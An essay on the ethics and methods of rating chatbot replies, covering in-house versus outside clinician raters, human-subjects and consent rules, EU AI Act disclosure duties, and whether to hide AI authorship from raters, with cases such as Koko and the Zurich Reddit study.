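The argument for using internal experts is stronger for hazardous subjects. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen has to read the explanation if it gives one. A company has good reason to limit such answers to a small group of people who already know enough biology to recognise which ones are dangerous.

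Internal experts also work closely with the people who write the company's policy. If the policy requires the chatbot to encourage professional help but doesn't specify how strongly, a staff clinician can ask the policy's author and suggest a clearer rule. An outside contractor may have only a written guide. Access to the author matters for questions on which experts disagree, such as whether a chatbot must remind users that it is AI.

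But clinicians who know the policy well may rate whether a reply follows it rather than whether the reply is good for the user. If the policy is wrong, they could give high ratings to harmful replies. They are therefore better suited to measuring compliance than to testing whether the policy works.

Staff can also train for longer and see the results of their earlier decisions. In the union's survey, participants had worked for their current employer for a median of one year. A clinician who has reviewed replies for three years may recognise a failure that a new contractor has never seen.

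### Conflicts of interest

An internal expert's salary, promotion and perhaps shares depend on the company's success. A clinician may hesitate to rate a chatbot as unsafe when that could delay a release colleagues have worked on for months, even without pressure from a manager. Colleagues who discuss difficult replies every week may also come to share blind spots.

Contracted experts have a stake in the results too, because they usually want more work. A clinician on a company's regular panel might worry that harsh ratings will lead to fewer invitations. OpenAI's clinicians weren't on its staff, but OpenAI built the network they belong to. Confidentiality agreements can stop staff and contractors from telling outsiders about a bad result.

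When a panel has few raters, each rater's attitude affects the average more. The average scores of the three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies had a standard deviation of about 0.29 points. If the team's five clinicians vary as much, the choice of clinicians alone gives the panel's average a margin of error of about 0.25 points. Three psychiatrists are too few to estimate this variation precisely, but a company shouldn't make a release depend on a difference of 0.1 points between its panel's average and the required minimum.

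No published experiment seems to show whether working for the developer changes experts' ratings. Studies in which the authors acted as raters come closest, but those authors also knew the hypothesis. Google's in-house experts rated more conversations in the DICES dataset as unsafe than crowdworkers did, which is the opposite of what you might expect from self-interest, but the experts also had different training.

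An experiment comparing staff and outside clinicians should include replies from a competitor's chatbot as well as the company's own, without names. An invented result shows how to read the ratings:

| | Company's chatbot | Competitor's chatbot | Company's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff clinicians | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Outside clinicians | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

The staff give the company's chatbot an extra lead of 0.3 points. General leniency can't explain this, because it would raise both chatbots' scores. But the staff may be applying the policy that the company trained its chatbot to follow. To tell whether the cause is this policy or loyalty, the company would have to train the outside clinicians in the same policy first. If the leads that individual clinicians give the company's chatbot have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an experiment with 20 clinicians in each group would have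 an 80% chance of detecting an extra lead of about 0.27 points. The experiment would cost a large developer little, though few may employ 20 clinicians.

### Safeguards

Until someone runs such an experiment, a company can limit the damage by having staff clinicians rate every reply and outside clinicians rate a random sample of the same replies. Someone who isn't responsible for the chatbot should draw the sample, and the outside clinicians' pay shouldn't depend on what they find. If the two groups' ratings differ, the company can look at which questions cause the difference. Where user data is too private to share, the outside clinicians could rate invented conversations about the same problems.

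Outside replication is a stronger check because the company doesn't choose the raters. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for GDPval's 220 main tasks, so another organisation can hire its own professionals and repeat the comparison. A company could do the same for sensitive topics by publishing invented conversations, its chatbot's replies and the rating instructions. Developers might then train new models on the published cases, so an outside group should keep other cases private for later tests.

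Companies should also publish how their raters disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas could study why physicians disagreed about HealthBench answers because they had each physician's marks. A range such as 71 to 77% doesn't allow that analysis. With anonymous marks for each reply, outsiders could see whether a few strict clinicians caused most of the disagreement or the whole panel was divided over replies about suicide. They could also check whether staff and outside experts had different thresholds for an acceptable reply.

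The company should decide how to handle disagreement among raters before it sees any ratings. Suppose three of the five clinicians think a chatbot is safe enough to release and two don't. A manager who chooses the rule afterwards can call that split a majority in favour or a serious warning, depending on whether the company wants to release the chatbot.

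## What research rules require raters to be told

In the United States, what researchers must tell raters depends mainly on whether the raters count as human subjects, the legal term for people whom a study investigates. The federal regulations on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, cover research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). Virtually all American universities also apply them to research without federal money, according to *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021). A committee called an institutional review board checks a study's risks and its consent procedure.

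### Data about raters and data from them

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher either obtains information through interaction and then uses or analyses it, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who rates a chatbot's replies gives researchers information, but it may only be about the replies.

| What the team does | What the data describe | Are the raters human subjects? |
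|---|---|---|
| Compares raters' scores for two chatbots | The replies | Probably not, but review boards differ |
| Labels the same reply "AI" for some raters and "counsellor" for others | How people react to a label | Yes |
| Uses raters' age and ethnicity to explain their scores | The raters | Yes |

A team that runs a label experiment is studying the raters, because it changes what they see and draws conclusions about how people respond. A team that uses demographics to explain ratings, as researchers did with DICES, is also studying the raters. In both cases, the raters count as human subjects even if they are anonymous, because the team got the information by interacting with them.

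Review boards disagree about whether plain comparisons of chatbots need review. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) quotes two university policies from 2022. Whittier College's board thought that questions about things or products, such as cafeteria menus, might fall outside the rule. Loyola University's board applied the rule to any study that used surveys or assessments and that researchers would publish. Rating a chatbot would probably need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

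Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who only judge material are extra members of the research team. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody considers them human subjects, so crowdworkers who do the same task shouldn't be considered human subjects either. Otherwise, every scientist who gave a colleague information for a study would be a human subject.

This argument is less convincing when the team hides something from the crowdworkers. A researcher who rates answers blind knows the reason for the blinding and has agreed to it, but a crowdworker who wrongly believes that counsellors wrote the chatbot's replies hasn't agreed to anything similar, so the two aren't doing quite the same task.

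*Beyond Fair Pay*, by Shmueli and colleagues, says that whether crowdwork is research on human subjects is sometimes a grey area, and warns that requiring ethics review for all of it could put universities at a disadvantage to companies. Kaushik and colleagues overstate this position when they say that Shmueli and colleagues consider all crowdwork in machine learning to be research on human subjects.

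Shmueli and colleagues mainly worry that simple tasks can reveal things about workers. For example, how someone labels hate speech may hint at their politics. Mechanical Turk also gives researchers each worker's ID, which is linked to the worker's name, email address and bank account. Shmueli and colleagues consider the ID identifiable private information, so a team that keeps it may have human subjects even if it only wants to compare two chatbots. The team can avoid this by replacing the IDs with codes that nobody can trace back to them.

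Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language technology conferences between 2015 and 2020, and only 14 of them mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. Some of the others may have had an ethics review without mentioning it.

### Splitting a study to avoid review

Researchers can sometimes avoid review without changing anything that happens to the raters. Kaushik and colleagues describe a loophole in which one team collects data from crowdworkers and publishes it with anonymous worker codes, and another team then uses it to study the workers. Both studies may avoid review because the first team didn't study the workers and the second never interacted with them or learned who they were. A single study that did both would need review. One team can also use the loophole by dividing its work into two projects.

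Kaushik and colleagues cite researchers who used published question-and-answer datasets to train models to predict which crowdworker had written a text.

A team could split a label experiment in the same way. It could show raters randomly assigned labels, release the ratings as a dataset for comparing chatbots, and analyse the label effect in a later study. Anonymising the data would protect the raters' privacy, but no board would have considered whether misleading them was acceptable. A strict board might still decide that the random labels made the first study research on human subjects.

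Kaushik and colleagues suggest extending the definition of a human subject to include people whose information researchers release without analysing it. The definition in force in June 2026 didn't include this change. Kaushik and colleagues also want review boards to consider related studies together, which is difficult because machine learning researchers often think of new questions after they have collected their data.

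Researchers may analyse existing ratings without intending to avoid review. Borgohain and Mariathas's study of physicians, for example, used ratings that OpenAI had already collected. A team that plans to publish individual ratings can ask raters at the start whether others may use those ratings to study the raters' judgement.

### Experts as contributors

Researchers may more naturally treat experts as colleagues than as participants. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts rate 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI playing both the counsellor and the client. The experts saw the three versions of the counsellor only as Moon, Star and Sun. Some experts were co-authors, and the others earned 500 yen for every three sessions.

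The paper describes the experts as professional collaborators or contributors who judged synthetic material. They gave written consent, and the researchers anonymised their ratings. The researchers decided that the study didn't need formal ethics review, but they acknowledge that no institution confirmed this.

The Common Rule doesn't govern this Japanese study, but its definition of a human subject helps show why it is debatable whether the experts were subjects. The study mainly aimed to see how closely four AI judges matched the experts, so the experts' ratings mostly served as a standard. However, the paper also reports how little the experts agreed with one another, which is information about the experts as well as the sessions. The ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four qualities and only 0.03 on the fifth.

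Kiuchi and colleagues were probably right to call the experts contributors, given the study's main aim. That label would be harder to justify for the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, because the psychiatrists' disagreement was the main finding and the researchers interviewed them about it.

Kiuchi and colleagues' decision would be more convincing if someone outside the team had made it. Shmueli and colleagues warn that researchers can't exempt their own studies from review. The Common Rule requires a review board to be involved in only some exemptions, but universities commonly require an independent decision for the rest.

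### Consent and deception under the Common Rule

If raters are human subjects and no exemption applies, researchers normally need their informed consent. Section 46.116 of the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* requires researchers to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. They must say that the study is research and that taking part is voluntary, and explain the study's purpose, what participants will do, how long it will take and its foreseeable risks.

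A team can probably meet these requirements without revealing who wrote each reply. Before raters agree to take part, the team could tell them that they will read replies to people in distress, that AI may have written some of the replies, and that the team won't say which until the end.

False labels require more justification. A board can let researchers leave out or change parts of the consent information, such as the study's true purpose, if the study meets several conditions:

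- it involves no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of everyday life or a routine examination;
- the researchers couldn't practicably do it with full disclosure;
- the change doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare;
- the researchers give participants the missing information afterwards, where appropriate.

Unless the board waives consent altogether, it must require researchers to tell raters what a reasonable person would want to know. It therefore has to consider whether raters would have refused if they had known the labels might be false.

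Under Section 46.104, brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree to take part can be exempt from most of the Common Rule if the data are anonymous or wouldn't harm participants if they got out. If researchers deceive participants about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only if participants agreed beforehand to be kept unaware of it or misled about it. The consent form could say that the researchers will mislead participants about part of the study's purpose and explain afterwards, without mentioning who or what wrote the answers.

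Both routes are harder to use for sensitive topics. The exemption excludes experiments that researchers have reason to think participants will find offensive or embarrassing, or that are likely to have a significant lasting effect on them. Shmueli and colleagues warn that disturbing text may expose crowdworkers to more than minimal risk. If a review board agrees that it does, the team can't use the usual procedure for changing or waiving consent. A team that wants to test false labels could use replies about everyday worries instead of suicide, but the labels might then have a different effect.

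### Psychology and economics

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective method without deception is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

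The condition about alternatives rules out false labels in many ordinary evaluations. For example, a team that only wants to know whether disclosure changes the ranking of two chatbots can find out without lying to raters. A researcher who wants to know whether an AI label would lower the ratings of a human counsellor's reply has a better case for deception, because that label has to be false.

Standard 8.07 also requires psychologists to explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when each person finishes and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants can then withdraw their data. The later deadline is useful with crowdworkers, who might tell others about the false labels while the task is still open. But until then the team has to keep a record of who gave which ratings, so that it can delete the ratings of anyone who withdraws.

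Standard 8.08, on debriefing in general, requires psychologists to give participants a prompt opportunity to learn about the study's nature, results and conclusions, and to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. For example, raters who saw a chatbot's medical advice under a doctor's name should learn that no doctor wrote it. The American Psychological Association is revising its code and took public comments until March 2025, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

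Experimental economists generally forbid deception, even with a debriefing, and some of their journals refuse papers that use it. They worry that people who have been lied to once will stop believing the instructions in other experiments. But many would let researchers withhold who wrote a reply, as long as they don't name a false author.

A team can follow the economists' rule and still change what raters believe. For example, a computer could pick one reply for each rater, choosing an AI reply 20% of the time for one group and 80% for the other. The team would truthfully tell each group its percentage and compare the two groups' scores for the same replies. If the effect is proportional to the stated probability, a label effect of 0.3 points would appear as a difference of 0.18 points. The team would need about four times as many ratings as with false labels, because the difference is smaller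 and the groups mostly read different replies.

### Platforms and conferences

Crowdwork platforms set their own conditions. Prolific has allowed deception as long as researchers debrief participants. Mechanical Turk's rules have mostly addressed other problems, such as requesters asking workers for personal details. Platforms can change their terms, so a team should check them before posting a task.

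The main machine learning conferences mostly ask authors to report what they did. The checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest, has asked for the full instructions to crowdworkers, their pay, any risks to participants and whether a review board approved the study. The Responsible NLP checklist, for papers submitted to the main language technology conferences, has asked similar questions and has also asked how the authors obtained consent. Neither has specifically asked whether raters knew that AI wrote the text, but readers can often work this out if authors publish the full instructions.

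### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to disclose the use of AI in certain situations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted.

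Article 50 probably gives most people paid to rate AI text no right to be told that it comes from AI. It requires developers to make sure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The guidelines exclude AI output that another person passes on, so raters who read saved replies aren't covered. Developers must tell raters who chat with the system themselves, unless an exception applies.

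Several exceptions could apply to live tests. The Act doesn't cover testing before a system's release, except in real-world conditions. It also excludes systems that researchers develop and use only for science. The guidelines give the example of a study on whether people can tell a talking AI from a human. Such a study may not qualify if it uses a commercial chatbot, because the chatbot also has other uses. Developers also don't have to disclose AI when it is obvious, as it probably would be to five clinicians testing their own employer's chatbot.

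Article 50 also requires disclosure of some AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as public health. The European Commission considers text published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it. Replies shown only to selected raters would rarely count as published, and they are meant to test the chatbot rather than to inform the public.

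Another part of Article 50 could make blinding harder. Developers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text and give people who encounter it a way to detect them. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. A watermark in the wording may survive when a team copies the reply into a rating form, so a determined rater could check whether AI wrote it.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't seem to prevent a team from telling raters that a person wrote a saved AI reply. But other laws still apply, and Recital 25 of the Act calls for all research and development to follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

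### Company evaluations

A company that tests its own chatbot without federal funding usually doesn't have to follow the Common Rule. The rule also defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a test that only informs a release decision might not count as research even at a university. If the company works with university researchers, their university may require a review.

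University researchers who want to give 200 crowdworkers false labels have to satisfy a review board, while a company can often run the same experiment on the same platform without one. Some companies have their own review committees, but they can usually choose whether to set one up and what it examines.

Companies still have to follow employment, contract and data protection law. Kaushik and colleagues think labour rules should protect crowdworkers who aren't human subjects. But these rules mostly cover things like pay and safety, and don't normally require an employer to tell raters who wrote a text.

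If a member of the American Psychological Association designs a label experiment inside a company, the association's rules on deception still apply. Its Standard 8.04, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, also requires psychologists to protect subordinates who are asked to take part in research. The five staff clinicians should be able to refuse without harming their careers, which is easier if their manager doesn't know who took part. If no professional code or outside review applies, the company can largely decide what to tell its raters about authorship.

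## Arguments for and against withholding AI authorship

A company that is free to decide what raters hear can mislead them to different degrees. Suppose its chatbot wrote a reply to someone in distress. The company could lie about the author, say nothing, or say openly that it is hiding the source:

| What the company does | What raters hear about the reply | What they may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
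| Lies | A counsellor wrote it | A counsellor wrote it |
| Stays silent | Nothing | A person wrote it, if nothing suggests otherwise |
| Hides the source openly | A counsellor or a chatbot wrote it | Nothing, though they may guess wrong |

In *The AI that wasn't*, a draft essay on experiments with AI, Collins (2025) calls a false statement deception by commission and leaving something out deception by omission. Some omission is unavoidable, as in Trott's example of a Turing test (*Informed consent is central to research ethics*), where people try to work out whether they are talking to a human or a computer. The researcher can't tell them which it is until the test is over, but participants know from the start that it could be either.

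Saying nothing about authorship is harder to judge because its effect depends on what raters assume. If they already suspect that AI wrote the answers, the company hides little by not telling them. But if the company expects them to think a person wrote the answers, and relies on that belief to get unprejudiced ratings, saying nothing has much the same effect as lying.

### What people assume when they hear nothing

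Two University of Michigan experiments suggest that people usually assume a person wrote what they are reading. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a job as a nanny or data analyst, or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers lightly edited them.

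Some participants learned that Alex had written every word and others that a chatbot had. A third group heard that it could be either, and a fourth heard nothing about the source. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers standardised the ratings, so 0 is about average:

| What participants heard | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
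| Nothing about the source | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote the email | −0.94 |

People who were told nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex as favourably as people who were told that Alex had written it. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit their own messages in the previous two weeks.

*People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, gave the same result for other kinds of message, including text apologies and a dating profile. Molnar writes in The Conversation that even frequent users of AI were no more suspicious when they weren't told the source.

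A team that tells crowdworkers nothing may therefore leave them believing that counsellors wrote the chatbot's replies. But the Michigan scenarios encouraged that belief by naming a human sender, which a rating task doesn't have to do. Other settings can produce the opposite assumption. The consulting managers who rated unlabelled research briefs thought that the analysts had used ChatGPT 77% of the time. A team that stays silent should ask its raters at the end what they had assumed.

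### The case for withholding

The main argument for withholding AI authorship is that knowing a text is by AI can change how raters judge it and make a comparison unfair. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) cite this kind of bias in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* as their reason for never telling raters which texts were by AI.

The risk that raters may mark down the chatbot's replies is a good reason to hide which replies it wrote, but not to hide that it wrote some of them. Raters who know only that some replies are the chatbot's can't single those out for lower ratings unless they recognise them. Withholding even that fact makes the comparison fairer only if knowing it would change the ratings in some other way.

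Withholding AI authorship also often does raters little harm. A crowdworker might spend 20 minutes reading replies to other people's problems, collect the agreed pay and then learn that a chatbot wrote half the replies. Many people would not mind. But the harm depends on what the rater cares about, which the team may not know unless it asks first. A therapist who fears losing work to chatbots may mind a great deal about having helped to improve one.

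Finally, the team can correct any false belief in a debriefing and let raters withdraw their data. This works well if the team reaches everyone before using the ratings, but it can't give raters back their time, and deleting a rating doesn't undo its effect on a model already trained on it. Raters who leave early won't see a debriefing on the last page, so the team should send it as a message to everyone who started.

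### The case against withholding

Some people don't want to help build AI. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had trouble recruiting more expert writers because their affiliation as AI researchers put writers off. Those writers could refuse because they knew who was asking. If the researchers had described the project only as a study of literary style, some of them might have contributed to work they object to.

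Someone who favors withholding AI authorship could reply that workers seldom know everything an employer will do with their work. But the team knows it is testing a chatbot, and can tell raters so in one sentence without revealing who wrote any particular answer.

Telling raters that the answers come from AI may bias the panel, because the people who stay may like AI more than those who leave. If a third of the therapists who read the invitation decline because of AI, the rest may rate the chatbot too generously. The team should record and report how many people decline at that point, but it shouldn't recruit objectors under false pretences to correct the bias.

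Some raters would not let themselves be moved by words they knew came from a machine. A rater who has lost a brother may be moved by a reply about grief, then feel cheated on learning that no one meant it. In the Michigan study, one participant imagined receiving a thank-you note from a close friend, Alex. On learning that AI had written it, the participant wrote that they "would be very upset and hurt". Raters, however, usually read replies to strangers.

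Supporters of withholding could also say that a guarded reader can't judge how moving a reply is. This argument matters if the team wants to compare the wording alone, but it matters less if the team wants to predict how users will react, because they will be just as guarded.

The last objection is that deceiving raters can harm other researchers. Collins shares the economists' worry that people who discover a deception will distrust later experiments. Because crowdworkers take part in many studies, the harm falls mostly on other teams, and the team that lied has little reason to consider it.

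Withholding AI authorship should do less damage than lying about it, since people expect researchers to withhold some information. However, crowdworkers who assumed a counsellor wrote every reply may not care about the difference when they learn the truth. If many teams withhold authorship, crowdworkers may also come to suspect AI in every task, and withholding it would then no longer prevent beliefs about AI from affecting the ratings.

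### Asking raters to agree to blinding

Raters can agree in advance to judge a mix of human and AI replies without knowing the source of each one. This meets most of the objections and keeps most of the benefit of blinding. For a comparison between the company's chatbot and human counsellors, the consent statement could read:

> In this study you will rate replies to people in distress. Human counsellors wrote some of the replies and our company's AI chatbot wrote the others. We will not tell you which are which until the end, because knowing could affect your ratings. We will use your ratings to decide whether the chatbot is ready for release, but not to train it. Some messages mention suicide, self-harm or abuse. You can skip any message without losing pay. You can also stop at any time, and we will pay you for the time you have spent. When the study ends, we will tell you who wrote each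 reply, and you will have two weeks to ask us to delete your ratings.

The statement gives people who object to AI a chance to leave, and warns those who would interpret sympathy differently if it came from a machine. It mentions training because someone may be willing to test a chatbot but not to improve it. If the company might later use the ratings for training, it has to say that instead.

The statement leaves out the share of replies written by AI, since raters who know that it is exactly half may start counting. It also doesn't cover false labels, because agreeing not to be told the source doesn't include agreeing to being given a false one. A team that plans to use false labels therefore needs raters' permission to mislead them.

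### Whether the warning changes ratings

In the Michigan experiment, telling people that the email could be by either Alex or a chatbot lowered their impression of Alex from 0.43 to 0.13. Zhu and Molnar explain such a drop with a simple model. If p is the probability that people give to AI authorship, then

impression when unsure = (1 − p) × impression if human + p × impression if AI

Putting in the averages gives 0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94), so participants judged Alex as if there were about a 19% chance (p) that a chatbot had written the email.

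Under the same model, the warning in a rating study should change the average rating by roughly the label effect multiplied by the change in suspicion. Suppose an AI label lowers ratings by 0.3 points. If the warning raises suspicion from 0 to 19%, ratings fall by about 0.06 points. If raters already put the chance of AI authorship at 77%, as the consulting managers did, and the warning lowers it to 50%, ratings rise by about 0.08 points.

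Both changes are small, but in the model, unsure raters only blend two judgements. A warning might also make real raters read more critically. However, the Michigan drop may be larger than a rating team would see, because participants were judging Alex's sincerity and diligence, which depend on whether Alex wrote the email. Clinicians who check whether a reply asks about a suicide plan have less reason to care who wrote it.

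Warning raters about AI wouldn't change the comparison between the chatbot and the counsellors if it lowered the ratings of all replies equally, but the chatbot's ratings would fall more than the counsellors' if the warning made raters try to spot AI replies.

The team can test for both effects in a pilot:

1. Everyone agrees to a general statement that the researchers will hold back some information about the replies until the end.
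2. A computer randomly picks half the raters to see the warning about AI on the next page, before they read any replies.
3. Both halves rate the same replies, then say how many they thought AI had written and when they first thought of it.
4. The team compares the two halves' average ratings and, separately, the chatbot's lead over the counsellors in each half.

The team should also count how many people leave each half. If people who dislike AI quit after the warning, those who remain may give higher ratings, which could hide a real drop. Raters in the half without the warning aren't told that the replies come from AI, which is the situation the consent statement is meant to prevent. The pilot should therefore use replies about everyday worries and debrief raters as soon as they finish.

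A small pilot can rule out only large changes in the lead when raters are told that the answers come from AI. But a team that finds no large change has little reason to withhold AI authorship, because an error of 0.06 points is much smaller than the margin of about 0.25 points that comes from the choice of five clinicians.

### Three studies that hid something from raters

If AI wrote every answer, a team can tell raters so and still hide which condition each answer came from. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether trivial restrictions, such as a ban on commas, make chatbots' answers less complete. They paid ten evaluators with graduate-level education in science or engineering to compare restricted and unrestricted answers. The evaluators consented and knew they were assessing AI, but they didn't know which answer in each pair came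 from a restricted chatbot or what the restrictions were.

Telling evaluators that the answers came from AI left them with no false belief about authorship and let people who object to AI research decline. The researchers had good reason to hide the restrictions on the answers, because evaluators who knew about the comma restriction could have spotted the restricted answer immediately. A team comparing two versions of its own chatbot can also disclose that the answers come from AI without revealing how the versions differ.

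For *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) hired three English teachers to rate 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2. The teachers knew their ratings would help assess AI models, but learned who had written the stories only after rating all 400. This was close to open concealment, although Chiang and Lee don't say whether the teachers knew that some stories might be by people and others by AI.

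In the same study, Chiang and Lee also lied to the teachers to avoid stereotypes about AI. After the rating, they showed the teachers ChatGPT's scores and explanations for four stories and said that these came from another teacher. The teachers mostly agreed with the scores, but they may have been polite to a supposed colleague, so the lie may have replaced one bias with another. Chiang and Lee could have hidden the source without inventing a teacher by saying "another evaluator". Their institution had no ethics board that could have suggested this wording.

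Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study shows that withholding AI authorship can be harder on experts than on crowdworkers. In it, 28 expert writers compared one another's imitations of well-known authors with AI-written ones, as in the related study of AI trained on copyrighted books. The writers consented and an ethics board approved the study, but the researchers did not tell them during the judging which texts were by AI.

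A few weeks later, 21 of the writers took part in hour-long debriefing interviews. Before the interview, each received 15 pairs in which the AI text had won. In ten, it had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had preferred it to a colleague's.

Several writers were upset by this. One called it "deeply distressing", and another was "pretty horrified" because they had expected to be better at recognising AI. A third began to doubt their own command of language. One writer was more disappointed at having chosen the AI text than at seeing others choose it. Another planned to run all their students' work through AI detectors, and one had become "more paranoid as a reader, more suspicious".

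Most of what upset these writers was how good the AI was, and they would have found that out even if they had known about the mix from the beginning, so their reactions don't show that they objected to the blinding. The researchers had also picked only pairs that AI won, which made the news look worse than the overall results. Other writers were more curious than upset, and tried to explain the AI's success by the amount of text it had learned from.

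The interviews show that a debriefing can itself hurt, especially when professionals learn that a machine outperformed them. A team that debriefs counsellors should give them the overall result as well as the individual comparisons they lost, and let them choose whether to see how their own replies did. It should also send a written explanation to people who don't come to an interview, since seven of the 28 writers didn't.

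### People who never agreed to judge anything

Paid raters at least know they are taking part in a rating task. In January 2023, Rob Morris, a co-founder of Koko, announced on Twitter that the service had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people. Koko lets people ask other users for emotional support. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* explains that the users who gave support could have a bot draft a message, then edit, send or reject it. Koko ran the test without approval from an ethics board, and it produced about 30,000 AI-assisted messages in a few days.

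Morris reported that people rated these messages higher than purely human ones, and that response times halved. But he added that the approach failed once people found out a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress. Morris then told Gizmodo that the "people" who found out were himself and his team. He said users learned about the AI when they signed up, and that each message was marked "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

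Accounts of the experiment still conflict. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* reports that users disliked the replies once they knew about the AI, but Morris told Gizmodo something different. The Koko experiment is therefore weak evidence of how people react to hidden AI.

If Morris's account is right, Koko's users knew more about authorship than many blinded raters do. They still hadn't agreed to take part in a test. By the time someone in distress reads a note about who helped write a message, they have already asked for help and received an experimental form of it. The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that people seeking support are vulnerable, and that anyone who goes beyond standard care should "overly disclose". The ethicist Art Caplan, quoted in *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*,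 thought the experiment would set back the use of AI in mental health.

In Koko's favour, a person could check each message before sending it, and its helpers were already ordinary users. The test would have been much easier to defend if Koko had asked people whether they were willing to receive AI-assisted replies, and sent purely human replies to anyone who did not agree.

The University of Zurich experiment, which became public in 2025, is a clearer case of deception. Trott describes how researchers had language models pose as members of a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to persuade them otherwise. The forum has about 3.8 million members and bans undisclosed AI. The models invented personal histories, including those of a Black man and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In at least one condition, they also tailored their arguments to each person's likely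 background, which the researchers had a model infer from that person's past posts. The instructions for making these inferences falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators only after the study was over, a step their university's ethics board had approved. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that the bot had done little harm. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and that an experiment's novelty does not excuse it.

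Trott agrees that AI persuasion is a serious problem and that a realistic test with consent would be very difficult, but he doesn't accept that this justifies going ahead without consent. He points out that if AI persuasion is dangerous enough to need urgent study, the researchers can't assume their own use of it was harmless. They could have recruited people to debate on a private forum where any opponent might be an AI. This would have made the debates less natural but let people choose whether to take part.

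Withholding AI authorship was worse in the Koko and Reddit cases than it is in paid rating because the messages were meant for the people who read them. A Koko user might follow poor advice about their own crisis, whereas a crowdworker only rates replies to someone else's. Someone on Reddit might change their mind about domestic violence because of invented experiences attributed to a shelter worker. The Reddit users also couldn't withdraw, as raters can, because they didn't know they were in a study.

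### Presenting invented text as AI output

Researchers can also deceive people by telling them that AI produced something a person made up. Collins says this is common in research on how people use computers, where it is called "synthetic AI". In one of his examples, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed participants pictures of meals and advice, supposedly from an AI, on reducing the carbohydrates. They simulated the AI rather than training a model, because they wanted to control how often it was wrong and in what way. The simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time.

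Controlling what participants see is useful because a real system may not make enough mistakes of the right kind. But participants may think they are learning how reliable an AI is when they are seeing only what the researchers chose to show them. They may also not believe that the AI is real, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of how people treat AI.

Collins also criticises a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), which used a real model but told participants that it was 85% accurate. The model was right 71% of the time on its training data and 67% on new data. The researchers chose practice examples on which it did reach 85%, so participants who checked the claim would have found support for it. They defended the figure as realistic because real systems often do worse on new data than their makers expect, but it still misled participants who relied on the model.

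Researchers have less need to invent AI output now that they can get real answers from a language model and select those with the errors they want to study. They should then tell participants about this selection, at least in the debriefing, so that participants don't leave with a false idea of how often the model fails.

This also applies to the test replies a team uses to screen crowdworkers. Suppose a clinician on the team writes a warm reply that fails to ask about a suicide plan, to see who notices. If the instructions say the chatbot wrote every reply, the team has lied to its raters. Raters who notice the omission may also trust the chatbot less and mark down its real replies. The team can avoid both problems by saying at the start that it wrote some of the replies to check the ratings, and by putting those replies in a separate round before the real ones.
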